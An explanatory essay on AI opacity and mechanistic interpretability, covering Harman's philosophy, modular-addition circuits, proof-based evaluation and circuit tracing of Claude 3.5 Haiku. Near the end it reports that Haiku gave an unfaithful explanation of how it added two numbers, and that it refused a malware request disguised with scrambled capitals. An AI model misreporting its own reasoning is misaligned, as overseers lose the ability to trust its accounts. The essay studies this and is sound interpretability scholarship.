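Shanahan (2024) explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that a large language model, in the strict sense, is a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Suppose researchers identified every circuit in such a model, meaning every part that carries out a recognisable step. Harman would call this undermining, because it explains the model in terms of its parts. A defender of Harman's view could add that a model can survive changes to its parts. Engineers often round the weights to save memory, or adjust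 some of them to correct a fault, and people still call it the same model. So it seems to be something other than one exact set of weights.

Harman would call reducing the model to a record of everything it has written overmining, since the model could also answer questions that nobody has asked. Even a complete table of answers can leave out how a system works, as it did for the counting and comparing networks. The circuits and the record together describe the model's parts and its effects, but the defender concludes that the model itself is still missing.

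*Beyond Pattern Matching* reaches a similar negative conclusion without relying on Harman. It argues that language models are not adequately described as predictors of sequences, as systems of circuits or as something close to minds. But it also identifies something that needs explaining, which is that when training compresses text, statistical patterns survive but the links between a statement and the particular evidence for it do not. If that is right, a better account could include it. The failure of three accounts does not show that there is something every account must miss.

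The reconstruction is also unfair to research on circuits. An account of how a clock's cogs drive its hands explains the whole clock, which a list of the cogs would not do. Research on circuits similarly tries to show how a model's parts work together to produce an answer. If it succeeds, the explanation is no worse for not being the model itself, for the reasons already given about knowledge of a tree.

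### The same remainder in a three-line rule

Consider a lender who decides applications like this:

1. If the applicant is under 18, refuse.
2. If the applicant already owes more than a year's income, refuse.
3. Otherwise, accept.

Anyone can understand a lender's three-line rule in a few seconds. But Harman's theory implies that the rule withdraws exactly as much as a language model with 100 billion weights, so withdrawal can't be what makes the model harder to understand. Withdrawal also can't excuse a company from explaining a network's decision, because the lender could use the same excuse to keep its rule secret.

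Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, also starts from Heidegger but connects opacity with how networks differ from simpler things. Scientists can write down Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration and argue about its assumptions, but nobody wrote down the assumptions of a network with 175 billion weights. They emerged in training, in a space with far too many dimensions to picture, and Shakeri concludes that no one could fully put them into words even in principle. This explains why Newton's law is easier to discuss, but something with many dimensions can still have a short description. The input to a function that adds up a million numbers has a million dimensions, yet "add them all" describes the function completely. Researchers have to find out whether a particular network has descriptions like that.

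Withdrawal doesn't help them to predict what they will find. Let W be the claim that a model withdraws, and let E be the result of an experiment, for example that switching off a circuit changed the answer as researchers had expected. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives:

P(W | E) / P(not W | E) = [P(E | W) / P(E | not W)] × [P(W) / P(not W)]

Harman's claim makes neither success nor failure more likely, so the fraction in the first square brackets equals 1 and the odds do not change. A thousand experiments, whether they succeed or fail, should leave his followers as confident as before, so they cannot treat the present difficulties of interpretability as support for his claim.

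A defender can reply that metaphysical theories aren't meant to make predictions. The belief that the past was real doesn't predict any laboratory result either, and few people would give it up for that reason. This is a fair defence of holding the theory, but it also means that nobody can use the theory to forecast how far interpretability will get.

### What a perfect copy leaves out

Someone could read the eight numbers of the counting network over the telephone, and the person at the other end would then have that network. The weights of a large model take longer to send, but software can copy them exactly and check that every digit matches. Given the same input, code and random choices, the copy computes the same thing as the original. (Different hardware can round some sums differently, but engineers can trace and control that.)

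Copying a language model is an awkward case for Harman, who holds that a form always changes when it moves. A floor plan shares only its proportions with a room, so he can point to everything the plan leaves out. But a copied model shares with the original everything that determines what it computes. If the original has some withdrawn surplus and the copy has it too, then copying the digits was enough to pass it on. If the copy lacks the surplus, then the surplus makes no difference to any answer, because the two models give the same answers.

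Harman could say that the two copies are separate objects, each with its own reality, since one might end up in a hospital and the other in a toy. That is true, but people can discover it by looking at where each copy runs. He could also say that the disks differ physically, and that the digits are the same only for a machine that reads them. But the network's output depends only on the digits as the machine reads them. Anything else in the disk is therefore irrelevant to why the model gave its answer, and opacity, as Humphreys defined it, concerns only relevant elements.

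The best reply is that copying isn't understanding, which is true. A monk could copy a Greek manuscript perfectly without knowing any Greek. Likewise, making an exact copy of a model doesn't show that researchers understand it. But nothing in the manuscript was out of the monk's reach, because Greek was a language people could learn.

### File, running process or character

It is also unclear which object withdraws. Shanahan points out that a language model in the strict sense does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot app, and that people confusingly use the same term for both.

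Philosophers have proposed further candidates for what people are talking to when they use a chatbot. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses a list by the philosopher David Chalmers. A model is an abstract thing that could exist without any machine running it, and a physical instance is particular hardware running it for a time. A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever the hardware. A conversation thread can continue even if the company switches models partway through. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues for virtual entities tied to these threads, while *Where is the Mind?* favours virtual instances. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six ways to think of an AI's self, including as its weights, its lineage or its character.

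Harman doesn't have to choose, because his definition is broad enough for all of them. But people who ask for an explanation do have to choose, since what they are missing depends on what they are asking about:

| Object | Can someone copy it? | What people may not know about it |
|---|---|---|
| The file of weights | yes, exactly | which patterns in the weights matter |
| The running process | yes, if someone saves its full state | which activations led to this answer |
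| The character that users talk to | roughly, by starting a similar conversation | how it will behave in a new situation |

Researchers with full technical access can investigate each of these gaps, but their chances of success vary greatly from one gap to another. Saying that all three objects withdraw does not help them decide where to start.

*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) concludes that the self of a chatbot "has no inherent existence beyond the conventions of our language". If so, the chatbot's character exists only in relation to the people who talk to it. That makes it a sensual object in Harman's terms, and only real objects withdraw. People may then be unable to answer some questions about the character because there is no answer. Nobody can find out what Sherlock Holmes ate on his fifth birthday, because Arthur Conan Doyle never decided. Similarly, there may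 be no fact about which of two films a chatbot prefers, beyond what its weights would lead it to write in different conversations.

A defender of Harman's theory might fall back on a more modest claim, that people should be humble about explanations. Every account of a network leaves something out, and researchers can easily mistake a neat diagram for the machine. Humility is good advice, but on Harman's theory it applies equally to every explanation. Researchers have to test explanations to learn which ones to distrust and how much.

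### Explanations that arise in use

Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) reject the hidden remainder altogether. In *Emergent, not Immanent*, they draw on the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, who holds that things have no fixed boundaries before they enter into relations. Barad's model is quantum physics, where the pattern light makes after passing through two slits depends on whether anyone measures which slit each particle went through. Harman, who puts objects before their relations, would presumably call Barad's view overmining.

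Morreale and colleagues argue that researchers wrongly treat explanations as things that lie inside a model waiting for someone to dig them up. On that view an explanatory tool is like a lens or, if researchers admit some distortion, a mirror. The alternative is that an explanation arises from the model, the tool, the person and the context together. Let E be the explanation, M the model, A the tool, H the person and C the context. In simplified form, their contrast is this:

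- the lens: E = f(M);
- explanation in use: E = g(M, A, H, C).

They add that the person changes too, so that whoever finishes an explanation is no longer quite the one who began it.

Morreale and colleagues direct their sharpest criticism at research on circuits. To trace a computation, researchers build a replacement model, in which more readable features stand in for the original neurons. They then prune the resulting diagram and group related features under a label. Morreale and colleagues found that one group labeled "Michael Jordan" contained features that respond more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners. They call such accounts approximations of approximations. They say that the original model vanishes, and compare this to a story in which a people disappears as soon as an ethnologist studies it.

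The warning about labels is useful, but the model's weights are still on the disk, and researchers can test the replacement against them. The Michael Jordan example also works against the philosophy it is meant to support. Examples of what activates the features showed that the label was a poor fit. If there were no facts about the features apart from the act of interpreting them, it would be hard to say what the label got wrong.

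The Baradian view works better for an imaginary tool that Morreale and colleagues describe for a text-to-music system. A developer asks for a string quartet for a sacred ceremony, then replaces "sacred" with "religious", or removes music from a certain region from the training data. Several users describe how the sacredness of the result changes. The comparison might show that organs and choirs appear only when the data include music from that region. In another example, one probe (a small program that looks for a concept in the network's activations) classifies a string passage as melody, and a second classifies it as accompaniment.

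Both examples depend on people's concepts. Listeners decide what counts as sacred, and a passage may have no single correct label. But whether the organs disappear when someone removes the regional music depends on the system, regardless of who asks. So human interests can determine an explanation's subject and wording, and the explanation can still be true or false. Morreale and colleagues describe their framework as mainly conceptual and haven't built or tested the tool.

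They also cite Fazi's claim that human and machine abstractions share no common measure, which would be a much more serious obstacle than a choice of labels. Their ethical argument doesn't depend on Fazi's or Barad's claims. Whoever chooses which method to use, which results to show and whom to consult should answer for those choices. People who receive an explanation gain little if they have no power to challenge the decision.

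### Talk of black boxes as a shield

Murphy and Largacha-Martínez (2024), in *Black Boxes that Curtail Human Flourishing are no Longer Available for Use*, think the idea of permanent opacity is part of the problem. They compare the black box to Immanuel Kant's noumenal realm, the world as it is apart from all possible human experience. People who think of algorithms this way stop investigating them. They trace this habit to René Descartes, who separated the mind from the material world, and argue that later philosophers have shown that nothing exists for people independently of language and interpretation. They conclude that humans can understand anything they invent, and that "all algorithms are white boxes".

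This conclusion goes too far in the other direction. People can make something without understanding it, as they did when they brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was doing. This is especially clear when an automatic procedure sets the weights. Rejecting Descartes also does not make a long computation shorter. Murphy and Largacha-Martínez also go from saying that algorithms are accessible to saying that people can understand them. Like someone who infers from Harman that interpretability must fail, they mistakenly try to settle by general philosophy how hard a particular network is to explain.

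Murphy and Largacha-Martínez are more convincing about money and effort. Developers can build in markers that make a program's later behaviour easier to explain, and can document their training data, but both take time. Their article cites a proposal by Bender and colleagues that developers should budget for documentation and collect only as much data as they can document. A company that skips this work and then calls its system a black box is partly describing its own decision. However, Murphy and Largacha-Martínez don't examine a case in which a company escaped scrutiny this way, so their article shows how black-box talk could protect companies, but not how often it does.

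Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* makes a more careful version of the charge. It accuses the industry of pretending not to know things it does know, but accepts that the network's inner workings are a real black box and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was right to say so. A company may be unable to say why its model chose a certain word and still know what data it collected, which tests it ran and what instructions it gave the model. If it answers questions about those things by saying that nobody understands neural networks, it is using a real gap in knowledge to withhold information it could release from its files.

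## A small network whose method of addition was worked out

The best evidence that people can understand a trained network comes from a small one that learned to add. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained the network and worked out its method from its weights (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). Nobody had programmed that method, and it differs from the one taught in schools.

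The task was addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the hours start again after 12. Here the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 60 + 70 makes 17 (130 minus 113).

The network was a transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, but with only one layer and a little over 200,000 weights. It turns each input number into a list of 128 values, called an embedding. An attention step combines the two lists, and 512 hidden units that compute max(0, z) process the result. The network then scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score.

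Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest, apparently because it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

### Numbers as angles

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the network's method with a slide rule, on which people add lengths along a straight line. The network places the numbers on a circle instead, which has the advantage that a circle starts again by itself. The embedding of a number a contains the cosine and sine of this angle:

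angle of a = a × k × 360° / 113

The frequency k is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. This network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

At frequency 14, each step from one number to the next is a turn of about 44.6°. Leaving out full turns, 60 lands at 156.1° and 70 at 242.1°. The two angles add up to 398.2°, which is the same direction as 38.2°, and that is where 17 lands. The network has only the cosines and sines to work with, so it combines them using an identity from school trigonometry:

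cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

For 60 and 70 this gives (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) = 0.786, the cosine of 38.2°. A similar identity gives the sine.

The last step compares the angle of the sum with the angle of every possible answer c. It takes the cosine of the gap between them, which is 1 if they line up and less if they don't, and adds the results for the five frequencies. If all five count equally (in the real network they differ somewhat), some of the scores for 60 + 70 are:

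| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

With frequency 14 alone, the network could hardly distinguish 17 from 25, because their angles are only 3° apart. Frequency 35 puts them on nearly opposite sides of the circle. No wrong answer gets a higher score than the answer 33.

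### Removing the frequencies

Correct answers alone can't confirm this account, as the counting and comparing networks showed, so Nanda and colleagues checked the weights and activations. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeably present in the embeddings, and the later stages used five of them. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a single frequency accounted for most of the unit's activity.

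They also removed frequencies from the network's scores. Removing any one of the five greatly increased the network's error, and removing all five reduced it to guessing. But removing everything except the five lowered the error, which was already tiny, by 70%.

The account also explained the grokking. Nanda and colleagues tested the network at earlier stages of training, measuring how well it did with only the five frequencies and how badly it did without them. They found that the circular method had been developing since about pass 1,400. The sudden improvement came about 8,000 passes later, when weight decay (a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights) removed the memorised answers. According to Barez and colleagues, grokking is the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely.

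This refutes the claim that no trained network can be understood. An automatic procedure set the network's more than 200,000 weights, yet a description of its main method fits on a page. Someone who learns that method can predict what will happen when part of the network is removed. When the researchers deleted from the scores what the description left out, the network added slightly better, which counts against the objection Harman could still make, that the network exceeds the description.

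That result also shows that the description isn't exact, because the method it describes adds more accurately than the network does. The description explains why the right answer gets the highest score, but it doesn't explain all the small errors in the scores.

### A different method for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the clock and found that similar networks could learn another one. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, which always gives the two inputs equal weight. The clock method has to multiply cosines and sines, which ordinary attention can do. Constant attention can only average the two embeddings, which gives the point halfway between them.

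That point lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and so do 6 and 10. The first pair's midpoint lies towards 2 o'clock and the second pair's towards 8 o'clock, so both are on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the network picks the answer whose line is closest to the midpoint. But 5 and 11 also add up to 4, and because they are directly opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line.

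In symbols, with w for k × 360°/59, the two methods give an answer c these scores at each frequency:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c));
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor shrinks to zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% when it had three.

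Both methods can give perfect answers, so Zhong and colleagues had to look at the scores to tell them apart. In the network with constant attention, the score of the right answer depended heavily on how far apart the inputs were. When they isolated one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

Many of Zhong and colleagues' networks used neither method cleanly. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly met a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. For transformers with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others had arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left these for later study. So understanding one network doesn't guarantee understanding another that has learned the same sums.

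### The hidden units

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had "fully" reverse engineered the algorithm, but they knew only what went into the hidden units and what came out, not how 512 copies of max(0, z) turned one into the other. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues called this hidden layer the last remaining black box and explained it for pizza networks modulo 59.

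Their explanation uses a method for estimating the area under a curve, in which people fill the space with thin rectangles and add up their areas. Each hidden unit acts as one rectangle. Write t for the angle of a + b and u for the angle of c. As φ runs once round the circle, the exact area is:

∫ max(0, cos(t/2 + φ)) · cos(u + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(t − u)

The right-hand side is the clock score multiplied by ⅔, so it is highest when c is the right answer. In the network studied most closely, the rectangles came within 3% to 5% of the true area.

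Yip and colleagues also explained why the overall scores of this pizza network fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula. They found that most hidden units also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which helps when the inputs are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles of this kind but thought they played little part in the final answer.

### Whether any network uses the clock

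Researchers still disagree about how different the two methods are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats both as versions of one method resembling the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer down to a rough group, and only the right answer belongs to every group. In the table above, 25 belongs to the group for frequency 14 but not the one for 35.

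*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of trained networks and re-examines two that Zhong and colleagues published. In the supposed clock network, the values entering the hidden units formed the same flat disc of midpoints as in the pizza network. The paper concludes that the clock method is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

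*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports evidence that seems to favour the clock method. In its networks, which add modulo 31, the score of the right answer hardly depended on the distance between the inputs. Every network came out between 0.976 and 0.990 on a scale where Zhong and colleagues' clock network had 0.85 and their pizza network 0.17. The paper also reports that the clock's formulas explain 81% of the variation in artificial data built with the pizza method, so a good fit can't by itself show which method a network uses.

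These results may be compatible, because the disc appears in the input to the hidden units and the clock-like pattern appears in the output scores. Yip and colleagues had already found a network with both. The researchers broadly agree that these networks turn numbers into waves at a few frequencies and that the waves reinforce each other at the right answer. They disagree about the steps in between, and are using the weights to settle the question.

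### What "fully explained" leaves out

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also promise a "full mechanistic interpretation", but of simpler networks without attention. They argue that earlier work hadn't fully explained how the hidden units together produce an answer. On their account, each unit makes a noisy contribution to the answers' scores, and the noise mostly cancels out across many units. They prove exactly what scores remain for an idealised network whose units square their inputs instead of using max(0, z). When this network adds 3 and 5 modulo 23, the right answer, 8, scores 10.5 (up to a common multiplier). The doubles of the two inputs, 6 and 10, each score 4.75, and every other answer scores −1.

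They also replaced max(0, z) with other functions in a real network after training. With z² or the absolute value of z, the network still got every sum right. With z³, its accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly what guessing would achieve. Their theory explains the difference. The votes depend on the part of the function that is the same for z and −z, and z³ has no such part.

None of this explains why training leads to circles. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) separates the question of which circuit a trained network has from that of why training produced it, much as Søgaard separates inference-opacity from training-opacity. He et al. answer the second question for their own networks. In these, several frequencies compete within each hidden unit, and the one that prevails is usually one that happened to start out strong and well aligned. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron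 Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with a single hidden unit need not settle on one frequency.

"Fully" therefore meant something different each time. Nanda and colleagues had identified an algorithm, Yip and colleagues explained how one layer carried out a step, and He and colleagues explained how the units combined and where their frequencies came from. With each new question, researchers found something the previous explanation had left out, and they could explain at least part of it.

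### Grading an explanation by what it can prove

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure how good an explanation of a network is by turning it into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain level. A better explanation should give a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy.

They tested this on small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks pay far more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to most. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them and tried 102 ways of proving their accuracy. Three of these show the pattern (the figures are averages, and the amounts of arithmetic are approximate):

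| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's main parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use much more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks' true accuracy was 99.9%. Trying every input proves this exactly but requires no understanding of how the networks work. The shorter proofs use the explanation to skip most of the computation, but they have to assume the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something out, which lowers the accuracy they can guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore measures an explanation's accuracy by how tight the guarantee is and its simplicity by how short the proof is.

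On this approach, calling a network fully explained requires saying how short the proof has to be and how much it has to guarantee. In Yip and colleagues' account, the actual error of their rectangles was 3% to 5%, but the best limit they could prove without trying every input was much higher, at 48% to 70%.

Gross and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to what they call structureless noise, the small errors with no visible pattern that their description of each part of the network leaves. These errors do little harm in practice, but unless the reason is known, a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up, which can make the guarantee too weak to be useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors stay small.

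If they are right, part of a network's behavior would have a lasting unexplained remainder, of a kind that Harman's argument doesn't establish. Researchers could measure this remainder, and it would be larger in some networks than in others. It would matter much more to someone who needs a guarantee for every input than to someone who wants to know how the network finds the largest number.

### From 113 numbers to larger models

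Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models contain more circuits for harder tasks. Proofs also take manual work. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have extended them to modular addition and related operations, but that writing them by hand is the main bottleneck for larger models. The paper explores whether features that software extracts from a model could help.

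The method also extends to modular multiplication. Earlier researchers had reported that networks trained on this task used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) connects such networks to the clock through discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A network can look patternless until someone relabels its inputs, so a failure to find a short description is weak evidence that none exists.

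A model people actually use also shows signs of similar order. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. The model uses the same base-10 addition circuit for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The circuit consists of several parallel computations, each ambiguous on its own, that together single out one answer. But addition is a small part of what a language model does, and researchers already knew the rules of addition when they looked for the circuit.

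## Tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyme and adds two numbers

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a lightweight language model in the Claude family, released by Anthropic in October 2024. In March 2025, the company's researchers published two papers about how it works internally. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method for tracing the steps from a prompt to the next word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to poems, arithmetic, medical questions and other tasks. Unlike the modular addition networks, Haiku uses the same weights for thousands of tasks, and its hidden units don't have neatly separate roles.

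### Why one neuron responds to many things

A language model alternates between attention steps, which move information from one token to another, and layers of hidden units, or neurons, which process the information at each token. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so it is hard to understand the model by finding out what makes each neuron respond.

The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so training spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron ends up serving many concepts. Even two neurons can hold three concepts this way, if their values can be negative:

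- carrot: (1, 0)
- rabbit: (−0.5, 0.87)
- hunger: (−0.5, −0.87)

We can measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each neuron's value by the concept's number for that neuron, adding the two products, and treating a negative total as zero. If only "rabbit" is present, the readings are 1 for rabbit and 0 for the others, although the first neuron responds to all three concepts. If carrot and rabbit are both present, the neurons' values add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the reading for each of these concepts is 0.5. If all three are present, the values cancel to zero. So the arrangement works as long as few concepts occur together, which is true of most text.

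Anyone who knows the three directions can undo the mixing. In a real model nobody knows them, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to look for them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give its general form, which is roughly this:

- f = σ(W(x − b) + c)
- x̂ = Vf + b

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model, and f is a much longer list in which σ sets nearly every entry to zero. The autoencoder then computes x̂, an approximation of x, from f. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make the error ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping few entries of f active. Each entry is a candidate feature, and researchers usually label it by reading the passages that activate it most.

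An autoencoder shows which features are present at some point in the model, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder is a similar network that predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Their largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

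### From a replacement model to a graph

Substituting the transcoder's features for the model's neurons gives a replacement model, the kind of stand-in that Morreale and colleagues criticised. Ameisen and colleagues tested one with 10 million features on a small 18-layer language model, and it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because the researchers kept only those where the original gave the right token a probability below 80%. For Haiku, they report a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the small model, where 0% would be a perfect copy of the layers' outputs.

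A stand-in that picks a different word half the time can't explain much by itself. So for each prompt they add whatever is missing:

layer output = contributions of the active features + error

They also hold attention fixed at the pattern it had in the original model. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. But the error terms absorb everything the transcoder fails to capture, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, so the exact match is no evidence that an explanation is right. To judge that, one has to check how much the error terms contribute to the output.

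The next step is an attribution graph, a diagram of the computation for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. An arrow from a feature s to a feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) is the weight that connects them in the corrected replacement. With attention held fixed, the arrows into a feature simply add up to its total input. Arrows lead out of the error nodes but none lead in, so a researcher who traces a path back to one has to stop there.

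Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph by removing the nodes that influence the output least. Pruning lowers the graph's completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph rather than from errors or removed parts. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 scored 0.70 and one with 27 scored 0.58. Researchers then group related features by hand and name the groups, which loses more detail.

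The graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same answer as the original model in a different way. Researchers therefore test the graph by suppressing or boosting a group of features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For example, Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

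Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more broadly by switching off one feature and measuring the effect on another. The graphs ranked these effects fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Their predictions were reasonable one layer after a change but much worse many layers later, because errors compound. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the method.

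### A rhyme word chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A model that produces one token at a time could do this by improvising, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only at the last word, and the researchers expected to find that Haiku did so.

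Instead, the graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit". The rabbit features also influenced the middle of the line by promoting features for comparisons. These helped to produce the word "like", which leads naturally to "a starving rabbit".

Interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, the middle of the line changed to suit "habit". They also took features for "green" from another poem and activated them at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, activating features for "rabbit" or "green" in this way made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The second line of one poem, originally about a peaceful night, became "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In the carrot poem, the same change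 had no effect at any token other than the line break.

Lindsey and colleagues call this planning. The word is fair if it means only that the model represents the line's last word before starting the line, and that this representation shapes the words leading up to it. Nobody could have established this from the finished couplet, which would look the same if Haiku had improvised.

They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may have improvised, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. The graphs can't distinguish these two possibilities, which is a serious weakness for showing that a model is not planning something.

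### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Asked for 36 + 59, Haiku computes the last digit and the rough size of the answer in parallel. In simplified form, the graph looks like this:

| Path | What the features respond to | What they add to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | the sum ends in 5 |
| Rough size | one number is near 36 and the other near 60 | the sum is near 92 |

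The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The last-digit path adds modulo 10, much as the small networks add modulo 113.

The features that respond to a pair such as "6 and 9" work like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this middle step. A feature becomes active when the contributions of its two inputs add up to more than a threshold. If p(a) and q(b) are the contributions of the two numbers, with the threshold already subtracted, the feature's total input is F(a, b) = p(a) + q(b), and it follows that

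F(1, 4) + F(2, 3) = F(1, 3) + F(2, 4).

Suppose a feature responded to every pair that adds up to 5. Both terms on the left would be positive, so at least one term on the right would be positive, and the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So a feature can't detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. It has to build on features for narrower combinations.

The interventions mostly went as predicted. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the rough-size path hardly changed, but the answer became 98, as if Haiku had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if Haiku had added 6 to 6. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers not to make too much of such simple explanations.

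Better evidence comes from text that contains no explicit addition problem. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for "6 and 9" active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the next token was the year, 1995, which can be calculated by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 and 9", Haiku gave the year as 1998.

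Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. This method is correct, but the reply was unfaithful to how Haiku got the answer, because the graph for this conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying. They attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but it separately acquires its own way of adding as training adjusts its weights.

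Addition also let the researchers test their own labels for features, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature responded. They had made many mistakes when judging only from ordinary text, such as taking the feature for "6 and 9" to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. They worry that labels are less reliable for behaviors like refusing a request, where no complete list of cases exists.

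### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and the researchers say that even in those cases they discovered only a small fraction of what the model does.

The method sometimes fails for a known reason. Haiku was given a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, and it picked the option with 1945. The graph showed that it chose the letter attached to the correct option, but not how it recognised 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention steps that the method holds fixed. A later method, which Anthropic published on its Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2025, adds these steps to the graphs.

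Other failures are harder to fix. When someone asked Haiku to write malware and disguised the request with scrambled capitals and letters, Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from. A safety inspector would most want to understand how a model handles strange inputs like this, but they are unlike the text researchers use to train transcoders.

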